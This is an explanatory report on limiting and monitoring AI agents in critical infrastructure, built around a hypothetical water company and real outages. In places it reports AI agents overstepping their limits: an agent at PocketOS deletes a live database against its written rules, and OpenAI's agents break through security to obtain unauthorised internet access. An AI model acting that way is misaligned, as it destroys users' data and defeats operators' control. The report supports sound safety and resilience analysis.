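Each grade of fallback needs its own switching rule, and any rule can contain a mistake, so a system with many grades loses some of the simplicity that made the protective device trustworthy. The lower grades also run so rarely that a fault in them can go unnoticed, and HSE warns that the reliability of a protective system depends critically on how often staff test it. For the water company, float switches and one independent trip are probably more useful than five elaborate grades of fallback.

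Graded fallback works for processes that move towards a limit at a known maximum speed. But an AI agent on a cloud platform can delete a database with a single command, as one did at PocketOS. No measurement rises towards a limit beforehand, and no fallback controller can recover the data unless a backup exists. A monitor would have to reject the command before it ran, so someone has to decide in advance which commands the agent may never give.

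## The case for limiting what the AI may do

Some engineers would decide which commands an AI may give before designing any monitoring. They argue that monitoring will always miss some failures, because complex systems fail through combinations of faults that nobody has listed. They conclude that no single action should be able to do much harm.

Suppose the water company rents an AI agent to repair the computers at its three sites. If the agent can give 200 kinds of command, there are 8 million possible sequences of three commands, too many for anyone to decide which should trigger an alarm. With 20 kinds of command, there are 8,000. That is still too many to review, but if staff can easily undo each of the 20, most sequences can do little lasting harm.

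### Why people are poor monitors of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why having a person watch the machine does not solve the problem. Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, yet they leave people the tasks they could not automate and expect the same people to notice when the automation fails and take over.

Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly. Even a motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Manual skills fade without practice, and an operator who takes over needs time to work out the state of the plant, just when time is shortest. If a company uses a computer because it can weigh more measurements than a person, and do it faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The automation may also hide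 a fault by compensating for it. At the water company, the AI could speed up the pumps a little every day as a leak grew, keeping the pressure normal until the pumps reached full speed.

The most reliable automation may therefore need the best-trained operators, because its operators get the least practice. Bainbridge mainly recommended training, regular practice and better displays. Limits on the machine go further but address the same weakness, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. A talk published by InfoQ applies her ironies of automation to the use of AI during incidents.

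David Woods, a professor emeritus at Ohio State University, helped found resilience engineering, which studies how systems cope with events nobody planned for. He told Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, that organisations push ever more complex systems to run faster and more cheaply without enough attention to how they might fail. "We're cutting out the cross checks, we're cutting out the tests," he said. His complaint is about the organisations as much as the technology, and it would also apply to a company that uses no AI.

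Hochstein is more concerned with the agents. He expects them to repair many incidents successfully but thinks better models will be harder to predict. People can usually guess what a colleague will do, and a colleague who broke through the company's security to finish a task would seem unreasonable. OpenAI's agents did that in July 2026. If an agent can act in ways its operators would never expect, they cannot write an alarm for every such action.

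Neither Woods nor Hochstein lists limits there. The review by Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, comes closer to doing so.

### The CSIRO review

The researchers searched for work on AI and the security of critical infrastructure published between January 2015 and January 2026. They screened 250 sources and kept 226. They sorted the evidence with 50 questions, ten on each of five subjects: new capabilities for attack and defence, ways into a system, spread between systems, control, and the capacity to respond. They then merged the questions into 21 categories.

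One recommendation is to make "bounded deployment" the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. Its safeguards include narrow permissions, tools the AI can use only through a checkpoint, isolation from other systems, ways to undo changes, and human approval.

The review also proposes five criteria for judging whether a safeguard will work in real infrastructure:

- People can contain a failure soon enough after it begins. A fast detector fails this test if its alerts don't tell staff what to do.
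- Explanations help an operator decide whether to trust the AI, override it or switch to a fallback.
- The system stays acceptably safe when an attacker combines several methods, such as false data and a dishonest employee.
- The operator knows where each model and data source came from, and can quickly go back to an earlier version.
- Staff have a plan for incidents that involve AI, including how to isolate a model, preserve evidence and run the service without it.

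These criteria are the researchers' interpretation of the literature, and they did not test them on a working plant. Only 23 of the 226 sources dealt with the spread of failures between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. The researchers acknowledge that evidence on spread is sparse and say the counts show what people have published, not how often failures happen. The sparse evidence weakens the case for limits, because spread is one of the main dangers that limits are meant to reduce. The researchers also recommend bounded deployments as the default while listing their design as an open research problem.

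### Limits for the water company

The individual limits are mostly familiar, and the water company could apply five of them to its repair agent and its pump AI.

| Limit | Example | What becomes less urgent to detect | What staff still have to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can restart three named programs and read their logs | Harmful commands to any other equipment | Refused attempts, and any change in the permissions |
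| A cap on actions per hour | The agent may restart each program twice an hour | Long runs of failed repairs | Harm from the first two attempts |
| One site at a time | The agent installs an update at one site and waits a day before the next | Faults that appear within a day, before they reach the other sites | Faults that take longer to appear |
| Reversible steps | The agent moves a file to an archive for seven days instead of deleting it | A wrong deletion, which staff can undo for a week | Archived files that someone still needs |
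| Separate backups | A different account copies the data every hour, and the agent cannot reach the copies | A deletion in the live system, which costs at most an hour of data | Backups that do not restore |

A cap also helps with the pumps. The AI raises a pump's speed in steps of up to 100 revolutions per minute, one every five minutes. After a burst main, five steps take the pump from 1,000 to its limit of 1,450. The fifth step comes 20 minutes after the first, but the operators in the override drill needed 25 minutes to take control. If the company allowed the AI to add no more than 200 revolutions per minute in any hour, the first two steps would take the pump to 1,200, and it would stay there for the rest of the hour. Water would still escape from the main, but the operators would have time to take over before the pump sped up again.

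If demand on an ordinary morning requires an increase of 400 within an hour, the cap will prevent the AI from meeting it, and the upper floors will lose pressure. The company could lift the cap between five and eight o'clock, but it would lose the cap's protection during those hours.

The effect of a limit also depends on whether it lists what the agent may do or what it may not do. LeadDev describes software that stops or changes an agent's plan if the plan breaks a rule, such as never deleting databases. Like a list of alarms, a list of bans can be incomplete. An agent that may not delete a database may still be able to empty it one table at a time. A list of permitted commands blocks every command that nobody thought to include, which could include one needed to end an emergency.

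Some actions cannot be made reversible. For example, an operator cannot recall water that has left the plant with too much chlorine in it. Working on one site at a time does not help when all three sites rely on the same wrong forecast. Limits can also fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents gained internet access that the company did not allow. An operator therefore has to monitor the limits too, but checking whether a permission has changed is easier than judging every action an agent takes.

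### Should agents respond first?

*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that people are the bottleneck. Companies set their alarm thresholds high because every alarm may wake an engineer, so they ignore small changes that later become outages. Agents write most new code, and the software changes constantly. An engineer who gets an alarm has to compare several dashboards with recent changes, and often finds nothing wrong.

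If an agent investigated instead, an extra alarm would be almost no burden. Tane proposes that companies run thousands of checks, up from fifty now, including checks for a queue slightly longer than usual or a slowdown of 3%. The agent would close false alarms, fix what it could and page an engineer only for a problem it could not solve, with the evidence already collected.

This is a serious answer to Bainbridge's point about attention, since software can monitor for long periods without becoming less attentive. Tane is also closer to bounded deployment than his title suggests. He wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, although his plan also allows for automatic repairs. For a first trial, he recommends giving the agent read access only. The agent posts its diagnosis before any engineer looks at the alarm, and after two weeks the team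 counts how often engineers found something the agent had missed. He gives no results from such a trial, and he is building a company that sells this kind of product.

He and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise that a problem is too hard for it and page a person, or keep trying and make things worse. A cap on failed repairs makes this disagreement less important. After two failures, separate software could withdraw the agent's right to change anything and page an engineer, however the agent assesses its own progress.

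There is little data on which arrangement works better, and there appears to be no published comparison of the same agent with narrow and with broad permissions. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an evening when about 44 tests of a new service were not running and the company's AI model, Claude, traced the problem to a setting someone had switched on that morning. This is a single anecdote from the company that sells the model, and it concerns software tests, not a live service. The figures from Google, Microsoft and Tian and colleagues do not settle the question either. Google's AI only gave advice, Microsoft does not say how often its agent made an incident worse, and Tian and colleagues compared their agents with no agent, not with human engineers.

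A comparison of agents with and without limits would have to include rare disasters as well as average repair times. Suppose a company has 100 outages a year and an agent cuts the average from 60 minutes to 30, saving 50 hours. One bad repair that stops all three sites for 60 hours would more than cancel the gain. If the agent could change only one site, the same mistake would be equivalent to stopping all three for 20 hours. If waiting for approval also removed the saving in a fifth of the outages, the agent would save 40 hours, and the company would gain 20 overall. In a year without such a disaster, the limits would reduce the saving by 10 hours. The choice therefore depends largely on how often agents cause disasters, and nobody has published a reliable rate.

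### The outages of November 2026

A series of outages in the United States in mid-November 2026 soon led to an argument about AI. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country. A fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed bank transactions on 16 November, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline on 17 November.

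People blamed AI for different things. An AI might have changed a live system itself, written faulty code that people then installed, or only found security flaws that people then fixed too hastily. Limits on an AI's permissions would help most if it had changed the system itself.

*Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) and *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (IANS) report most of the organisations' own explanations, and Walker reports the bank's.

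| Organisation | Its own explanation | AI's role on the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A hidden defect from a fix it began installing in July, exposed by heavy traffic and reduced capacity | Absent, according to Microsoft |
| FAA | Two sites flooded its network with data, and a contractor had been installing a router at one of them | No evidence of any |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug | Possibly involved, if the bug came from a patch for a flaw that AI had found |
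| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance | Possibly involved, for the same reason |

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, blamed hurried patches for some recent outages. He said AI was finding security flaws so quickly that organisations were installing many fixes at once on systems not built for it. His spokesperson told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that botched patches had played a part in the outages at the NSA and the banks. In his formal statement, however, Warner called his assessment preliminary, named no affected systems and gave no technical findings, IANS reports. He attributed the FAA's outage to physical upgrades instead, according to WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*.

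The Washington Sun, relying on three sources, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches were behind outages. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes the report, and Tangermann (2026) retold it in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. Tangermann's headline goes too far, because the report attributes the outages to the installation of patches, not to an AI taking down a network.

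Officials gave several explanations for the outages. Walker reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing. Two days later, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and associated with maintenance and technical changes. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), he had also linked the NSA outage to patches for PHP, a programming language used for websites. That supports part of Warner's account, but it remained unknown whether AI had found the flaw the patches addressed.

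Independent engineers were more doubtful. Liz Fong-Jones of Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, told Walker that the outages had little in common and were cascading failures of a kind engineers have known for decades, with "nothing to do with shipping code with AI". Figures from Downdetector, a website where users report outages, also suggest caution. Americans filed nearly 6 million reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year, but there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

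There is good evidence that the number of patches has risen. TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (2026) cites data from the security company Qualys showing that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. The increase makes Warner's account plausible, but it cannot show what caused any particular outage.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, is the most detailed later finding. It confirms the hidden defect and describes three ordinary conditions that together exposed it, none of which would have caused an outage without the defect. Although no AI took part, this is the kind of unlisted combination that proponents of limits predict. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to make its failure zones smaller, which would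 limit how far a fault could spread, whatever its cause.

If Warner is right about the banks and the NSA, restricting an AI's permissions would not have prevented those outages, because people installed the patches. To prevent such outages, the caps and the rule of one site at a time would have to apply to every change, including those made by people. But that would slow patching and leave known flaws open to attackers for longer.

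### Records that would settle the dispute

For each outage, investigators would need a log of the changes made before it, with the time of each change and the account that made it. If removing one change ended the fault and restoring it on a test system brought the fault back, that change was very probably a cause. The change order should give the reason for the change. If the change was a security patch, the record of the flaw should show who or what found the flaw, and the code's history should show whether a person or an AI wrote the patch.

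The approval record also matters, including which tests staff ran or skipped and what information the approver had. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. If so, a human signature would be weak evidence that anyone had considered the risk.

Even with complete records of the failures, investigators would need to know how many patches caused no trouble to tell whether AI had made outages more common. Suppose one patch in 1,000 causes an outage. On average, a company that installs 60 patches a month will have an outage about every 17 months, while a company that installs 1,200 will have more than one a month, even though its patches are just as safe. If patches for flaws found by AI failed more often than others, the problem would lie in the patches or their testing, not just in their number.

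Outsiders have few of these records. Hanson reports that the organisations have mostly investigated themselves and that no federal agency has published an account covering all the outages. The FAA's investigation continues, and the regulator of national banks plans to examine the JPMorgan outage. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board has had no members since January 2025, and it never had the power to demand documents. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a new board with that power, but his bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

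## Is there enough time between detection and harm?

Operators need to know whether a detector is accurate and whether its alarms leave enough time to limit the damage. A detector that recognises 99 of every 100 failures doesn't help if its alarms arrive an hour after a tank has run dry. Researchers usually judge detectors by their accuracy, but Thapa and colleagues use the whole time from detection to containment as a criterion for this reason.

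This time covers six steps, from sensing the change to confirming that the response has worked. Monitoring is fast enough only if:

sensing + alarm + diagnosis + decision + action + confirmation < time to serious harm

Both times in this comparison are measured from the start of the unsafe behaviour. Accuracy still matters, partly because false alarms use up time. If ten alarms arrive together but only one is real, and each takes three minutes to check, staff will spend an average of 13.5 minutes on false alarms before they reach the real one.

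Suppose the water company's AI runs a pump against a closed valve. The trapped water heats up and wrecks the pump after 25 minutes. The sensor takes 90 seconds to register the heat, and the software takes 30 seconds to raise an alarm. Diagnosis takes five minutes, getting a manager's approval takes 20, switching off the pump takes one, and confirming that it has stopped takes two. The total is 30 minutes, which is five minutes longer than the pump lasts.

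A detector ten times faster would cut the first two minutes to 12 seconds and the total to 28 minutes and 12 seconds, so the company would still lose the pump. Even an instant detector would not save it. But if operators could stop a pump without approval, the total would be ten minutes with the old detector. The company could still require approval to restart the pump, which is less urgent.

### Three incidents on one timeline

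PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026) that an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent was supposed to be doing a routine task in a test environment, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

CrowdStrike, which sells security software for company computers, sent out a faulty file that made Windows computers crash and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The Stack reports that more than 8.5 million machines were affected.

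Google Cloud's outage of June 2025 began with a change to the rules limiting each customer's usage. The new data contained blank fields and spread to every region within seconds. The software that checks customers' requests then crashed worldwide, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata, a customer, reposted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

| Time after the start | PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 |
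|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The database is gone after nine | The file starts to reach computers | The faulty data reaches every region |
| 10 minutes | The founder has alerted the hosting company | Computers are crashing | Engineers have found the cause |
| 40 minutes | | | Engineers have switched off the faulty check everywhere |
| 78 minutes | | CrowdStrike withdraws the file | |
| 2 hours 40 minutes | | | The last region recovers |
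| 30 hours | The hosting company cannot yet say whether the data is recoverable | | |
| 3 days | The data is back | | |
| 10 days | | About 99% of the usual number of computers are online | |

An AI took the harmful action in only one of the three incidents, the one at PocketOS. The agent acted alone, although nobody had meant to put it in charge of the live database. CrowdStrike describes its faulty file as a set of detection rules, separate from the AI in its product. Google Cloud's *RESOLVED* (2025), a summary of its outage, attributes the outage to an invalid automated update, and the full report doesn't mention AI. Conventional automation therefore caused the other two incidents, but an AI with permission to send the same file or data could do the same damage just as quickly.

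No alarm could have prevented the deletion of the PocketOS database. Crane contacted the hosting company, Railway, within ten minutes, but the deletion had finished long before. Thirty hours later, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup, and rental offices could not find bookings for customers waiting at the counter. Railway eventually recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

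Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty file sooner would have reduced the harm but not prevented it. The file reached an average of about 109,000 computers a minute, so about 545,000 would have received it even if staff had withdrawn it after five minutes. The number would probably have been higher, because computers that were already online could download the file first. Withdrawing the file also didn't repair machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the fault.

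Google's engineers started work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had built in a switch to turn off the new check when they installed it two weeks earlier, but still needed about 25 minutes to get the switch ready and 40 to apply it everywhere. In the large Iowa region, so many copies of the software then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. An instant diagnosis would have shortened that by at most ten minutes.

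### How fast people respond

Few operators could match Google's ten-minute diagnosis, and the worldwide crash was hard to overlook. AWS engineers took 50 minutes to find the cause of their October 2025 outage. In February 2026, a faulty change to a safety filter made many requests to Google's Gemini AI models fail. The automatic alert took 17 minutes, and engineers needed another hour and 41 minutes to restore the service fully, according to Google Cloud (2026). Conventional software, not the AI, caused that failure.

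Customers usually wait longer for an explanation. GitLab's *Incident Review*, a timeline kept by a software company that uses Google Cloud, records that Google's public status page acknowledged the June 2025 outage about an hour after it began. More than an hour after that, GitLab learned that Google had identified the cause, which Google's engineers had by then known for two hours. A water company that rented its AI from a cloud provider might therefore have to choose a response without knowing what was wrong.

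On 20 October 2026, a data centre in Google's London region lost its electricity supply. Its batteries could carry the load for about five minutes, long enough for the diesel generators to start. But the controller never started them, because it measured voltage on a second supply line, which staff had disconnected for repairs. Staff had to restore power before the batteries ran out. They tried to switch to a standby line remotely, but the same reading blocked their command. The servers lost power after seven minutes, and staff restored the supply after 61.

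Google Cloud attributes the failure to a design flaw and a misconfigured controller, and its report does not mention AI. Google's engineers received their first automatic alert four minutes after the servers lost power. The company has since written a manual procedure for starting the generators or switching the power supply before the batteries run out, and on-site staff practise it twice per shift. Rehearsing a set procedure may be the only way to fit diagnosis, decision and action into five minutes, because staff who know the steps by heart have little to work out.

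These incidents were all serious enough for the companies to publish a report, so their response times can't be taken as typical. But they suggest that people often need more than half an hour to contain an unfamiliar failure, even with expert staff and good tools. AI may shorten this, mainly by speeding up diagnosis. Google measured a 10% time saving when AI suggested the cause. The same saving would cut the water company's 30 minutes to 27, which would still be too late to save the pump. Agents that also carry out repairs could save more time, but those that Tian and colleagues tested almost never finished a repair in time.

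### Check, stop or wait

An operator can choose the protection for each kind of action by comparing the time to serious harm with the response time. The comparison should use a slow response time, not an average one. If operators usually stop a pump within ten minutes but need 40 minutes one time in 20, they will miss a 25-minute deadline one time in 20.

If the harm is done before even software can react, the action needs a check beforehand. If software can react in time but people can't, it needs an automatic stop. The rest can wait for a person. For the water company, the result might look like this:

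| Action | Time to serious harm | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes the customer records | Seconds | A check beforehand |
| An agent sends new pump limits to all three sites | Less than five minutes, when the AI next sets the pumps | A check beforehand, then one site at a time |
| The AI speeds up a pump after a main has burst | 20 minutes, against 21 to 25 for the operators in the override drill | An automatic stop |
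| The AI draws a tank down towards its fire reserve | Four hours | An alarm to a person |

The check before an action has to work even if the agent ignores its instructions. According to Crane, the PocketOS agent had been given written rules against destructive commands and admitted afterwards that it had broken them. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rules did not prevent the deletion. Crane wants hosting companies to make every deletion require a confirmation that an agent cannot supply by itself.

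Automatic checks can fail too. CrowdStrike used a program to check each file before release, but a bug in it let the faulty file through. Staff trusted the result, partly because four earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble. The company already released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own computers, but it sent these smaller files to all customers at once. After the outage, it promised to release them in stages too.

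A staged release only catches faults that appear during the stages. Google installed the code behind its June 2025 outage region by region, but the faulty part did not run until two weeks later, when new data went to every region at once. Google now plans to spread such data gradually, with enough time to detect a problem before it reaches the next region. It would also help to run new code with deliberately incomplete data during the first stage, because longer stages alone would not have revealed this fault.

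Railway lengthened the time to harm instead. Before the PocketOS incident, customers who deleted data through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion sent by a program took effect immediately. A Railway employee knew of this difference and explained it in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about data that another customer lost on 13 April. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the delay now applies to both kinds of deletion.

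With a 48-hour delay, Crane's ten-minute response would have been fast enough to save the data, though the service might still have stopped briefly. The delay gives a person time to cancel a wrong deletion without having to approve thousands of harmless ones in advance. It doesn't protect the data if nobody notices the wrong deletion within those 48 hours.

### When containment does the harm

Automatic stops are fast, but they can be wrong, and a small error rate adds up when software makes many decisions. Suppose a detector checks the pumps at one site every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and wrongly stops them once in every 1,000 checks. It would then cause about 105 needless stops a year. If each one left customers without water for half an hour, they would lose more than 52 hours of supply a year.

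If the detector also prevents one failure a year that would have cut off the water for 12 hours, the company would still be better off without the automatic stop. With a detector that made one wrong stop in 10,000 judgements, customers would lose water for only about five hours a year, and the stop would be worth having. Both detectors would look excellent in a published test that reported only their accuracy.

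A milder response reduces the harm from errors. If the software handed control of the pumps to the float switches instead of stopping them, customers would probably notice nothing, and staff would have time to check whether the alarm was real. For an agent in a cloud service, the equivalent is to suspend its permission to make changes while the service keeps running.

Deploying a defence quickly can also cause damage. CrowdStrike designed its smaller files for quick release because attackers keep changing their methods, and slower releases leave customers exposed for longer. Quick release is reasonable for a file that blocks an attack already under way, but the file of 19 July was meant to gather data on possible new techniques. Testing it on a small group for a few hours first would probably have added little risk for customers.

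During the London power failure, automatic systems moved work from the dead servers to neighbouring data centres, as designed. The sudden demand overloaded those data centres, and some customers who had nothing running in the failed building also got errors. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI-driven protective systems may amplify a disturbance in a similar way if they react to each other. Once the power was back, Google's engineers held back some services because starting them would have made it harder to recover the storage systems. Software instructed to restore everything as quickly as possible could have prolonged the outage.

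Shutting off a system by mistake does the most damage when many others depend on it. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took the hosting company offline, according to an introduction added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). That single account supported the services of many other businesses. The water company could let software suspend the AI at one site immediately, but require an operator's confirmation before suspending it at all three.

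## Can monitoring at one site catch a failure that spreads to others?

Suspending the AI at one site only helps if the fault is confined to that site, and monitors there may not show whether it is. Suppose pipes connect the water company's three sites. Each can pump up to 400 cubic metres an hour, and customers in each area use 300. If the pumps at the first site stop, the other two have to supply 450 each. Their pumps run at full speed and each site's tank supplies the missing 50 cubic metres an hour, so the pressure stays normal. If each tank holds 400 cubic metres above its fire reserve, both sites start using the reserve after eight hours.

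At the second site, the monitors record high demand and nothing else unusual. The alarm for the fire reserve goes off after six hours, but it does not show where the extra demand came from. Anyone comparing all three sites would notice within minutes that one had lost 300 cubic metres an hour and the other two had gained the same amount. Monitors at one site can therefore catch a failure once it reaches that site, but someone has to compare sites to see that it is spreading.

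### Four routes between sites

The first route is transferred load. As in this example, the remaining sites take over a failed site's work. The sites fail one after another, and the load at each rises before it fails. The gaps between failures tend to shrink because fewer sites share the same work.

A faulty shared update or configuration makes sites fail at almost the same moment, whether they are busy or idle. If the operator installs it in stages, sites fail in the order they received it, and those without it keep working. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025) attributes a disruption of more than eight hours in October 2025 to a faulty configuration change in part of its Azure cloud.

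Sites can also depend on a shared service, such as a login system or an AI model. If that service fails, every site that uses it has trouble at once, even though nobody has changed anything at the sites. The software vendor Messageware blames a shared login system for a Microsoft 365 outage in August 2026 that took about two days to resolve, though Microsoft had not published a definitive cause.

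The last route is an agent with access to several sites. Suppose the water company's repair agent misreads a fault and makes the same bad repair at the first site at 2:00 a.m., the second at 2:04 and the third at 2:09. Neither load nor software versions explain this order, but the agent's account appears in each site's log just before the failure.

| Route | When sites fail | What the failed sites have in common | First response |
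|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred load | One after another, as load rises | Too little spare capacity | Stop moving load to them, and refuse some of it |
| Shared update or configuration | Almost together, or in order of installation | The same new version | Stop distributing it and restore the old version |
| Shared service or AI model | Almost together | They all use the service | Switch to a fallback that does not need it |
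| One agent with wide access | In the order of the agent's actions | Commands from the same account | Withdraw the agent's access at every site |

The wrong response can make things worse. If a bad update has broken one site, moving its work to a site with the same update may break that one too. If an agent is causing the failure, suspending it only at the site where the alarm went off lets it continue at the others.

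### How many sites one failure brings down

R is the average number of further sites that each failed site brings down. If R is 0.5, one failure leads on average to half a further failure, that half leads to a quarter, and so on. Including the first, the expected total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This gives two failures at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the failures can continue until no sites are left or someone stops them.

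The formula assumes that R stays the same however many sites have already failed, that nobody intervenes, and that there are plenty of sites left to fail. The last assumption doesn't hold for the water company, which has only three sites and so cannot lose ten. Outcomes also vary widely around the average. If the number of further failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.9, about 41% of first failures cause no others, while a few eventually lead to dozens.

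An operator can estimate R from its records. If 20 incidents involved 40 site failures, 20 of them were first failures and the other 20 followed from earlier ones. R is then 20/40, or 0.5. This estimate is valid only if one site's failure caused the next. If a bad update disables 50 sites at once, the same calculation gives 49/50, or 0.98, although no site brought down another. An operator who believed that figure might buy spare capacity, which would not protect the sites from another bad update.

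R can also jump within minutes. Take 100 servers that together can handle 100 units of traffic:

| Event | Servers working | Traffic | Load on each server | Further servers it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 100 | 70 | 70% | 30 |
| 14 servers go out of service | 86 | 70 | 81.4% | 16 |
| Traffic rises by 15% | 86 | 80.5 | 93.6% | 5 |
| Seven more servers fail | 79 | 80.5 | 101.9% | None |

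The sixth of those seven failures pushes the load past 100%. With all 100 servers in service, 19 could have failed without the same traffic overloading the rest.

When one of 86 working servers fails, the load on each of the other 85 rises by about one percentage point, both before and after the rise in traffic. But a server at 94% load is far more sensitive to that extra point than one at 81%. Suppose the extra point raises each server's chance of failing by 0.1 percentage points at 81% load and by two points at 94%. R is then 85 × 0.001, or about 0.09, before the rise in traffic and 85 × 0.02, or 1.7, after it. At 1.7, failures can spread through the whole group, so an R estimated from quiet days is of little use for judging the risk in the busiest hour.

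### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

The outage that began on 12 November 2026 involved both a shared update and transferred load. It affected the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and to many other Microsoft services.

In July, Microsoft had begun installing a Windows fix written for these servers. The fix contained a defect called lock contention, in which many tasks wait for the same resource. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, explains that this used up a server's processor capacity and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had mostly tested weaker ones. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

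Microsoft has two gateway systems of different designs so that many services can move from one to the other, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, moved to the gateway that Exchange Online uses, where nearly 14% of capacity was out of service. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, first attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but Microsoft's final report (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance.

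| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that serves Exchange Online |
| 16:20 | Users begin to lose access as American traffic nears its peak |
| Less than two hours later | More than 80% of the servers have stopped responding |
| By 19:20 | Microsoft rules out a traffic spike as the cause |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers have reversed the faulty change on part of the capacity |
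| 14:17 | Webmail works normally worldwide |
| 16:10 | The impact on users ends, after 23 hours and 50 minutes |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

These times come from El Cronista (2026), Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). El Cronista gives the 80% figure for North America only, while Lamanna had earlier applied it to the whole gateway.

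When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic software moved that server's users to healthy ones. In a statement quoted in Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage*, Lamanna said this "happens often" and normally keeps the service running. An R calculated from those earlier failures would therefore have been close to zero. This time, the extra traffic triggered the same defect on the next server, so a series of routine transfers spread the failure.

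Partitions between groups of servers and between regions should have contained the defect. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that they failed "due to a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe. Other operators would want to know what that issue was, because working partitions might have limited the same defect to a regional outage.

The first diagnosis took about three hours. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects the company's public messages from that day. The first message described trouble with mailboxes in the Americas. A later one said that a core process on the servers was becoming overwhelmed and that the steps taken so far had not helped as much as expected. An overwhelmed server looks much the same whether users are sending more requests or fewer servers are sharing them. Engineers can tell these apart by comparing total traffic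 with traffic per server. In the example above, if half of the 86 servers fail, traffic to each remaining server doubles while the total stays at 80.5. Engineers should count users instead of requests, because people and programs retry failed requests, which inflates the total.

Recovery was slow for several reasons. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old, so engineers had to write an update. Each server then had to leave service, restart, receive the update, restart again and rejoin the others. Waiting traffic overwhelmed the first servers to return, so engineers updated and restarted large groups together, in some cases more than half a region. Teams and several other services could move to the other gateway and recovered earlier, but Exchange Online could not move "for scale reasons", according to Office Watch.

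IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes Microsoft's statement that the cause was "not related to cyber or AI", and El Cronista says the final report ruled out AI tools. No outside investigator has published a finding on whether AI was involved, but the outage can be explained without it, since conventional traffic software can spread a failure by itself.

Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that Microsoft will divide up the gateway's capacity and change how it distributes traffic and how Teams responds to a failure. These are sensible ways to handle transferred load, but they would not have revealed the defect.

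### Cloudflare and the bot detector's file

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, much of the network failed because of a configuration file for a machine-learning model. The model scores every request to indicate whether a person or a program sent it, and the file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses. Cloudflare replaces this file every few minutes on every machine in its network because attackers change their methods quickly.

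Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions made the query that builds the file return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it could accept no more than 200. The new file exceeded that limit and crashed the software. The monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) found that within minutes a significant percentage of the Cloudflare-dependent services it monitored were returning errors, as one would expect from a shared file.

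AI was involved in this outage but not in control, since none of the model's decisions caused it and conventional software built and distributed the file. A file unrelated to AI, such as a list of postcodes, could have caused the same outage.

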